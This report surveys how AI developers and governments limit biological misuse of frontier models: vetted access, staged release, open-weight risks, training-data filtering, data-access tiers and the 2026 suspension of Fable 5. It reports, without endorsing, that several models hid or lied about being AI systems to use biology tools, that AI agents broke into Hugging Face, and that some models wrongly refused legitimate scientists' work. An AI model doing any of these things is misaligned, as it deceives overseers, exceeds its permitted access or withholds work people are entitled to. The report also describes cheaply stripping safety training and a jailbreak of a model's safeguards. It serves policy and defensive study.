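Biologists waited longer for trusted access than security teams did. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic expected to admit some biomedical researchers within weeks, but that Dianne Penn gave no clear timeline for a broader programme of vetted access to Mythos 5. Later that summer, Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it was still blocking life science research in its most capable model. The first scientists had joined its Life Sciences Verification Program by September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and by late November others could apply. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government.

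OpenAI offers several routes to access its models for life science work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected existing customers, while *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its ordinary models for biology. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life science model, has a separate application form, OpenAI's *Request access*. When OpenAI launched that model in April, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants would need strong security and governance controls. OpenAI also gives GPT-Rosalind to people building biological defences, under the programme announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

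| Programme | Who can get in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research |
| OpenAI: Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but no help with weapons |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations that supply details of themselves and their planned uses | OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biology |
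| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions doing legitimate, beneficial research | OpenAI's most capable life science model |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Selected developers and government partners | GPT-Rosalind for work on biological defences |

The Irish Times reports that Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme, but gives no details of how the company vets applicants. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, told the newspaper that the same information can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, which is the reason for vetting people as well as their questions.

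For its Special Access Program, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned use of the model. Explaining the appeal of this approach in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that drug companies routinely handle dangerous biological material under their own protocols, so AI companies can "piggyback on those protocols". A company's biosafety officer probably knows its staff far better than an AI developer could, but a developer that relies on institutions' protocols depends on how carefully each one applies them.

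Developers continue to monitor users after granting them access. By default, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, then deletes it in almost all cases. Thirty days is short for a biology project. The beginners in Active Site's trial worked for about eight weeks, so by the end of a similar project, the questions from the first month would normally have been deleted.

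Anthropic is also introducing a system for companies that don't want to share their research data. The customer stores the data on its own cloud infrastructure, software checks it, and by default the customer does any human review. This protects trade secrets, but a laboratory may have to investigate its own staff.

### What identity checks can catch

In the five cases Anthropic disclosed in September, the users hid their country while asking for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to War on the Rocks. Ordinary account checks had not kept them out. A programme that confirms each applicant's job with the employer would be harder to get past, because the applicant would need a false institution as well as a false location.

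But the people in those cases were working scientists, and a check that looked only at qualifications might have admitted them. It is harder to establish whom a scientist works for. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A laboratory in such a programme could have experts with genuine credentials and good biosafety rules. Governments may know which laboratories to distrust, which is a practical reason for Anthropic to run its vetting with a government.

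Identity checks are no better than monitoring at showing what someone intends. Anthropic's disclosure of the five cases "met some skepticism", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, which carries a Reuters report. The cases are good evidence that people evade location rules, but much weaker evidence that the people involved were making weapons.

Trusted access protects the public partly by keeping the number of users small. Suppose 10 million people use a model, ten of them would misuse its biological abilities, and a programme admits 5,000 users. If the ten were no more likely than anyone else to be admitted, the expected number of attackers in the programme would be 0.005. If all ten applied and the vetting rejected nine, one would get in. That attacker would also be more dangerous than a typical member of the public, because they had convinced the developer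 that they had the skills and facilities to use the model. The quality of the vetting therefore matters most when attackers are trying to get in.

### Widening access in stages

Anthropic opened Fable 5's biological abilities in steps, first to the public for everyday questions and then to vetted researchers for professional work. At each step of a staged release, the developer should learn something that helps it decide whether to take the next. In the early stages, developers quickly learn about wrongful refusals because scientists complain about them, but they learn much less about rare misuse.

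If *n* people use a model and none of them misuses it, a standard statistical approximation puts the upper limit on the misuse rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. With 1,000 users and no known misuse, the true rate could still be 0.3%. If the developer then opened the model to 100,000 people, that rate would mean 300 people misusing it. The first users of a trusted-access programme also differ from the public, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy.

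The approximation assumes that the developer would notice any misuse. The victim of a cyberattack may discover it within days, but a biological project could continue for months after the model's last answer. Three months without a known incident among a new group of users might therefore mean only that nobody has finished. A developer can learn more by testing each stage directly, for example by paying testers to apply for access with false identities.

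### Temporary and permanent restrictions

Withholding a model indefinitely avoids the risk that a filter will fail or that access will go to the wrong person. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, but for biology it has so far withheld particular abilities and released the rest of the model. Either restriction delays the risk only until someone else offers the same ability with weaker protection.

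Let D be the planned length of the restriction and L the time until a rival catches up. The head start is whichever is shorter, so the earlier formula for the exposure window becomes:

E = max(0, P − min(D, L)) + R

The table keeps the earlier example of 180 days for preparations (P) and 100 days for the response once scientists have identified the pathogen (R). For L, it uses two estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) puts the lag at about eight months, and SecureBio estimates about four.

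| Planned restriction (D) | Rival catches up (L) | Exposure window (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 240 days | 190 days |
| 180 days | 240 days | 100 days |
| 365 days | 240 days | 100 days |
| 365 days | 120 days | 160 days |

If defenders need six months to prepare and rivals are eight months behind, restricting access for six months works as well as restricting it for a year. If rivals are only four months behind, they will catch up 60 days before defenders are ready. The developer cannot prevent this by extending the restriction, but it can help defenders work faster.

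It therefore makes sense to end a temporary restriction when a particular defence is in place. For example, a developer might limit help with engineering viruses until most DNA suppliers screen their orders, or until vaccine makers have passed a realistic 100-day drill. A permanent restriction is justified only if no achievable defence would make the ability safe to release. This is arguably true of contagious pathogens, since R leaves people exposed for 100 days however well they prepare. But a permanent restriction by one company achieves little once its rivals have caught up.

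Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have named a defence milestone for biology. Anthropic tied the general release of Mythos-level abilities to safeguards that reliably prevent misuse, and it planned to give more biologists access while it improved those safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for access concern the applicant's research and security. None of these conditions depends on DNA screening, stockpiles of respirators or vaccine capacity. Anthropic built its original 2023 safety policy on promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we must add these safeguards". One example was a model that could help someone develop biological weapons. A defence milestone would add a condition about the world outside the company to promises like these.

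Developers have an understandable reason to avoid such a condition. Unlike a classifier, which they can finish themselves, a vaccine programme depends on Congress to fund it, so a restriction that waits for one could last for decades. A developer could deal with this by naming both a milestone and a date on which it will reconsider the restriction. Policymakers would then know which defence the developer was waiting for, and outsiders could see whether anyone was building it.

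A restriction may only postpone the harm if there is no plan for using the extra time. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's handling of COVID-19. Strict controls suppressed the virus for about two years, but the country relied on less potent vaccines and too few elderly people took them. A wave of deaths followed when the controls ended. Ee and Kraprayoon write mainly about cybersecurity, though they expect similar problems in biology. They want governments to choose which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them.

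### Who bears the cost

Trusted access allows some beneficial research that withholding the model would stop. Scientists also have a reason to accept restrictions. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that a single mistake would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, which would take years to recover. He also said that scientists had not yet agreed on how much risk AI poses in biology.

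Anthropic's results suggest how much the excluded researchers may be missing. Its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. When outside laboratories tested proteins that Mythos 5.1 had designed for 12 targets, nearly half attached to their target as intended, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and finding a protein that binds to its target is only an early step in developing a medicine. Axios noted in April that no drug designed entirely by AI had completed phase 3, the last large trials before approval. It is therefore uncertain how much patients lose from a few months' delay, but the loss may be large if even one of the drugs works, because delaying early research usually delays the finished drug.

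pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from researchers when Fable 5 came out, because it sent biology and chemistry questions to an older model. A large drug company can at least apply for better access. It has security staff, a biosafety committee and perhaps an account representative at OpenAI, whom an institution must contact to request an application to the Special Access Program. A small laboratory may work just as safely but have less evidence of it to show the vetters.

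Laboratories in poorer countries face a further obstacle. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations, though it was working with the government to include foreign ones. A Nigerian laboratory developing a vaccine for Lassa fever, which is common there, could not have joined at that point, however good its biosafety. OpenAI is paying the access costs of developers who work on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, provided they pass vetting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

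Anthropic's position is awkward because it both sells the model and does biology research. Its scientists were using Mythos 5 to design proteins before most outside researchers could. It has announced plans for its own early-stage drug programmes, has reportedly paid about $400 million in stock for the company Coefficient Bio, and has built a laboratory, which a spokesperson said was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic intends to work on diseases that drug companies find unprofitable, so it may not compete directly with many applicants, but it still has a commercial interest in who else gets to use its best research tool.

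Ee and Kraprayoon point out that restricted access also makes a developer's claims harder to check, since few outsiders can test the model. SecureBio wants a national standard to replace the current mix of company decisions. Under that standard, developers would not give unverified users advanced biological abilities by default. A shared standard might also help small laboratories if passing one check gave them access to every developer's models. SecureBio leaves open who would decide that a model had become dangerous and whether some abilities need stricter limits.

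### Slowing development

Unlike any limit on access, pausing development leaves no new model for anyone to steal or leak. It would also give slow tests, such as Active Site's laboratory trial, time to catch up. However, a pause does nothing about the models people already have, and it delays useful abilities in every field along with the dangerous ones in biology.

The most prominent recent call for a slowdown concerns a different danger, AI systems acting on their own. In September Amodei warned that a future AI could cause catastrophic damage if it were more capable than the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed its five biological cases at around the same time, and they fed into the same debate. Anthropic's formal commitment to delay development has a similar focus to Amodei's warning, since it covers only models that can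 automate AI research.

A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks that slowing the development of frontier models would do less against biological threats than against cyberattacks. The most important programs for designing viruses are specialised tools that predict how proteins fold, how drugs bind or how a virus might evade immunity. These tools cost a fraction as much to build as a frontier model, so a pause among the largest companies would hardly affect them. The researcher also thinks they are likely to produce cures before they cause harm, which strengthens the case against holding them back.

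This is a strong objection to relying on a pause, but the two kinds of AI are less separate than it implies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a viral shell would assemble. In Anthropic's drug design work, Mythos 5 also chose and ran specialised tools by itself, recovered when they failed, and matched or beat skilled human operators. A general model can therefore help people use specialised tools they couldn't have operated alone. Slowing frontier development would delay that help for beginners but make much less difference to experts who already know how to use the tools.

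## Open-weight models and control of training data

Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that store what the model has learned, it can no longer restrict, monitor or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the open-weight model, run it in private and alter it. Later repairs don't reach the copies people have already made, so safety depends heavily on how well the developer judged the model before release.

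CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could detect the worrying biology projects it disclosed in September partly because it runs a closed system. Companies that host open-weight models could also monitor their users, but someone with something to hide can run the model elsewhere.

A testing mistake also lasts longer with an open-weight model. As an invented example, suppose testers miss a dangerous ability that creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year. If the model is hosted and the developer corrects the mistake after three months, the total risk is about 0.25%. If the model is open-weight and people can use it for five years, the total risk is about 4.9%, nearly 20 times as much. The difference would be smaller if somebody else soon published an equally capable model. But the risk can also grow after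 release, because people can train the open-weight model further and connect it to better tools.

### Removing the safeguards

In a study Steph Guerra described in 2026, her team at RAND tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. The team found that the models had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and safeguards that were easy and cheap to remove. Guerra thinks many capable actors could remove them too.

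According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large, older model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about 100 training examples to remove an older model's safeguards. Because safety training leaves the underlying knowledge in place, a little further training can reverse it. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the result is less predictable with the largest models, which often work less well afterwards.

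Many open-weight models will often answer dangerous prompts without any tampering. On the BioTIER test, SecureBio found that even the most cautious of them refused less than half of the dangerous prompts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it.

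Open weights can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe because their developers monitor and control how people use them.

### The lag behind closed models

SecureBio says open-weight models trail closed ones by four months. This matches Epoch AI's estimate, which is a general measure based on many kinds of test. The UK's AI Security Institute gives a range of four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives six to twelve months, based on research from 2024 and 2025.

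None of these figures measures the lag in biology, which may be shorter or longer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports a comparison that OpenAI made in August 2025, before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. So there was almost no lag on that test, though similar scores don't show that the models would be equally useful in a laboratory.

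An open-weight model can also catch up in one ability while trailing in most others. Moonshot claimed to CBS News that its Kimi K3 was still behind the leading closed models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. For someone judging a release, the relevant lag is the one in the particular dangerous ability.

That lag limits any head start, because withholding an ability achieves little once an open-weight model has it. The developer can give defenders more time by warning them before it releases its own model. With a four-month lag, a warning two months before release would give them six months in all, which is enough to update DNA-screening software but not to build a vaccine factory. If defenders need longer, a rival can agree to restrict its model later only if it hosts the model and hasn't published the weights.

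### Testing for the worst case

Before publishing weights, a developer needs to know what the model could do after an attacker modifies it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case assessment must include *malicious fine-tuning*, which is further training meant to make a model more dangerous.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone trained it to cause harm. To make one version as capable as possible in biology, they gave it web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. They trained another version on hacking challenges, then compared both with other open and closed models. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because it judged that the model would add little to the existing risk.

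That reasoning is less reassuring when every developer uses it. If each of ten successive open-weight models made an attacker 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, each increase would look minor, but together they would raise the attacker's chances by 63%. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem in their biological thresholds by comparing each new model with the tools available in a fixed year.

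Few developers test their open-weight models thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes for open weights, and most met none.

### Filtering the training data

An attacker who has the weights can discard any filter that runs outside the model, so a lasting safeguard has to be in the weights themselves. One way to achieve this is to stop the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. *Data filtering* removes such material before training begins, usually in these steps:

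1. Collect examples of the material the model should not learn, and make a list of terms that are common in it.
2. Search every training document for those terms, and keep the documents that contain few or none of them.
3. Pass the remaining documents to a classifier that separates hazardous biology from ordinary biology.
4. Remove the documents the classifier flags, and train the model on the rest.
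5. Test what the finished model knows, then try to restore the missing knowledge.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, followed this approach with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They drew their terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. About 8% of the main training documents contained at least two of the terms. In the strictest version, they removed all of these without using the classifier. In another version, they used the classifier for the last part of training, which let them keep more ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

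To avoid working with dangerous information, O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on related but fairly harmless facts. When the models could not compare a list of answers, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, though they caution that removing so many documents could have effects that standard tests miss.

The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by earlier methods. Most of those methods were forms of *unlearning*, which is meant to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. One of them, *circuit breaking*, trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing.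 Filtering and circuit breaking failed in different situations.

| Challenge | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Further training on relevant biology | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, supplied with the question | Failed | Held |
| Further training on biology, plus the passage | Failed | Failed |

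Combining the two methods protected a model against more kinds of attack, but it didn't help with the last attack in the table. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the true facts harder to recover. This did little good and often increased the filtered models' test scores.

Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train these models, and anyone able to run this much further training could afford to run more. O'Brien and colleagues expect finding good training material to be harder. Another team had spent more than $200,000 making the harmless data and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used. That cost might stop an individual, but it would be a minor obstacle for a state weapons programme.

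Filtering training data fails when someone gives the model the answer, but this may matter less than it appears to, because anyone who can find a passage can also read it. Still, a beginner may not understand a research paper they find, and a filtered model that knows ordinary biology could explain it. This weakness could be useful in a hosted model, because the developer could filter the training data and connect the model to a library of sensitive papers only for verified scientists.

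### Working out what the filter removed

A more capable model might infer facts that the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* could not determine whether this would happen, because small models have little ability to infer missing facts. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that as AI agents improve, resistance to tampering will only affect how much tampering costs. For example, an agent might collect the missing papers and organise the extra training for its user.

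How far this objection applies depends on the information removed. Many laboratory methods differ only slightly from those in ordinary textbooks, so a capable model could probably reconstruct them. It is much harder to deduce how a mutation changes the spread of a virus, because the effect depends on complicated interactions in cells and whole organisms, and scientists usually have to measure it. Filtering should therefore remain effective for longer against the design of new pathogens than against help with known ones.

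Even that advantage may shrink. Some models can already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will grow, without laboratory measurements of each mutation's effect. Those predictions and the viral-shell predictions of Anthropic's Mythos-class models suggest that models can learn about viruses from less specific data.

### Biological design tools

Developers of biological design tools have fewer safeguards to choose from. A program that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence receives no requests in ordinary language that it could be trained to refuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that the safety training used for chatbots transfers poorly to these models.

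A survey found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Its researchers examined 57 of the most advanced and classed some as potentially dangerous. Of the potentially dangerous tools, 61.5% were fully open source. The researchers found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to get. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about the open tools and data from universities and research institutes than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

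General-purpose models are making biological tools easier to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could carry out the first steps of using them, which may reduce the expertise a person needs. One possible response is to build tools that block AI agents. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that such barriers don't work at present, largely because several leading models hid or lied about being AI systems.

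Some developers of biological models have filtered their training data. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the data for their protein-design model, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of the data for their whole-genome model. Evo 2 did badly at predicting how well human viruses would function.

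Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on data from 110 viruses that infect people. According to Chan and colleagues, the retrained model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. The experiment gives filtering some support, since the missing data affected what the model could do. But it also shows that a developer's filter offers limited protection when anyone can download the data it removed.

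### Biosecurity Data Levels

One response is to control the data itself. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter controls on data more likely to help a model design a dangerous pathogen. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) presents the idea in *Science*.

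| Level | Data covered | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that threaten animals cross between species, survive outside a host or avoid detection | Users must prove their identity |
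| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Each use needs approval |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural ones | Users must pass screening first |

For the top two levels, researchers would work in a *trusted research environment*. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. Scientists already study health records this way, as in England's OpenSAFELY. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. A laboratory that trained a model on the most hazardous data could not take the weights out of the environment.

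Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded scientists, but only newly created data. The controls would therefore not undo the retraining of Evo 2, which used existing data. They would mainly stop future models from learning from better data.

This could still be a substantial benefit, because good data is scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), part of a series on a US National Academies report, notes that there are few high-quality datasets outside areas such as protein sequences and structures. Measuring what mutations do takes laboratories, money and expertise, so there are fewer sources of data to control than computers that can run a model. If the most hazardous data stayed under control, developers could also publish their models more safely, because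 an attacker would have less data to retrain them with.

Advocates of open science worry that restricting data would cause delays, especially during an epidemic, when vaccine designers need the virus's genetic sequence immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, but someone would have to make that decision quickly, when the same data would also be most useful to an attacker.

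Similar controls already exist for human genetic data, where US committees can take months to decide on access, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to challenge. Universities also tend to reward researchers more for publishing an open tool than for running a restricted service, which costs money for as long as people use it. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guaranteed deadlines for access decisions, an independent appeal and public money for a shared secure system. Without that money, the controls would burden small laboratories most.

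Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University and a co-author of both papers, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the data. She objects to posting it where "no one can track who downloads it". She also notes that developers have no expert guidance on which data is dangerous, so some guess. The proposed levels would be a starting point, but Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and say the system will need revising if models can learn dangerous skills from unrestricted data.

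### Rules for publishing weights

Open-weight models have safety benefits. Hugging Face used them to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models.

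Their argument is strongest for software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. It is weaker in biology, where the slow stages of making a vaccine come after its design. However, open weights would help laboratories that can't get trusted access. For example, the Nigerian vaccine researchers excluded by Anthropic's launch terms for Mythos 5.1 could download an open-weight model and run it without permission. The Singapore Consensus adds that keeping some models closed could hinder open science and concentrate power.

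The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Models have since overtaken human experts on most biology question sets, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* finds that governments still have no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restriction.

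Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release, alongside better safeguards and stronger public defences. There is a good case for making those thresholds stricter than the ones for hosted models. A developer unsure whether a hosted model is safe can release it with extra safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but few safeguards last once weights are published, so the same doubt is a reason not to publish them. In the hypothetical example of a five-year release, a missed danger causes about 20 times as much risk in an open-weight model as in a hosted one. At that ratio, the developer should accept only about a twentieth of the chance that its tests missed a danger.

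Other proposals restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers block models from helping anyone get past DNA screening, but offer tiered access to some other biological abilities. They also mention a proposal to leave the most hazardous abilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, and reserve them for accredited researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise rejects a simple choice between open and closed models.

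Any of these rules would be less effective if only one country adopted it. Z.ai and Moonshot, which make two of the strongest open-weight models, are Chinese. RAND's nine measures include safeguards for open models, and several of the nine depend on other countries' cooperation. A rule could still be worthwhile in a country whose developers are ahead, because it would delay the first open release of a new ability.

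A developer that wants to publish weights could train two models, one on filtered data and one on the full data. It could publish the filtered model and offer the other only to verified scientists. Unlike Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards, these two would differ in what they had learned. Training a second large model would be expensive, and before publishing the filtered model, the developer would still have to test how much of the filtered-out knowledge an attacker could restore.

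## What governments can require and what they have done

A developer that filters its training data or holds back a model until defences are ready usually does so by choice. Governments can make developers submit to tests or delay a release, and can pay for defences that no AI company would build alone. In 2026 the US government gained considerable influence over when companies release new models, though Congress had passed no law giving it that role. It has used this influence mainly for cybersecurity.

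### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems. It gave federal agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own networks and to help others, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get better security tools. It gave the Treasury the same deadline to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms the findings, and decides which repairs and patches should come first.

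The order also sets up a process for new models:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyberattacks and cyber defence.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other *trusted partners*.
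4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly rules out requiring a licence or permit to release a model. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*.

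This design suits a patchable risk because it gives defenders a way to find flaws, report them and distribute repairs, much as Project Glasswing did. The order never mentions biology. The NSA would have no reason to designate a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Even if the NSA did designate it, the clearinghouse would have no patch to distribute.

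The order also has a weakness in its own field. It requires officials to look for grants for detecting vulnerabilities, but Glasswing's partners found flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the whole programme depends on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the next fiscal year. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and threats could become targets.

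### Time to test and time to build

Officials and companies had argued over how long the government's access should last. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The 30 days in the final text come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The text sets no minimum period for those partners to work with the model before the public gets it.

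Testers can do a lot in 30 days. SecureBio took only eight days to show that one unreleased model beat human experts on its question sets. Ninety days would cover the laboratory work in a trial like Active Site's, but not the analysis of the results. However, defenders gain nothing while the government is testing unless someone warns them.

The table compares a 30-day and a 90-day government review, assuming that trusted partners get a model 60 days before its public release and attackers get its abilities only on release day. It uses the earlier examples of a software fix that takes 28 days, one that takes 104 days because users are slow to install it, and an unknown pathogen that requires 180 days of preparation and a 100-day response.

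| Government review | When defenders hear | Head start | Exposure: quick software fix | Exposure: slow software fix | Exposure: unknown pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At the end | 60 days | 0 days | 44 days | 220 days |
| 30 days | At the start | 90 days | 0 days | 14 days | 190 days |
| 90 days | At the end | 60 days | 0 days | 44 days | 220 days |
| 90 days | At the start | 150 days | 0 days | 0 days | 130 days |

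A longer review does not help defenders who are told only when it ends. An early warning helps them even if the review is short, although it will sometimes be a false alarm because no one knows the results yet. A health agency could still use the warning to check its stocks of respirators or test its plans, which would be worth doing anyway.

Trusted partners also need access before attackers have it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, objects to the idea that the best defence against someone with a dangerous model is to give the same model to people with good intentions. If both sides have it at once, the defenders lose their advantage.

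### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to SecureBio, the officials raised their concerns with Anthropic informally because no established process existed.

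On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

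Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. The Amazon report included one working exploit demonstration, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including some of its own weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders argued in an open letter that the ability was not unusual. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

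Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in his letter lifting the controls that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and give Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. The department reserved the right to restore the controls.

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Anthropic could switch off a hosted model in an evening and restore it later, but a serious attack might have done lasting damage. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, two more weeks of public access would have been hard to justify.

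But the government imposed the restriction before it had established how serious the problem was. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If officials had asked for that assessment first, they might have settled for a quick repair.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem. The Atlantic Council points out that they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, but that this order applied to a whole class of people. The order allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5 but barred a foreign hospital's security team from using it. The government then negotiated the settlement in private, so the next developer still doesn't know what would trigger or end a suspension.

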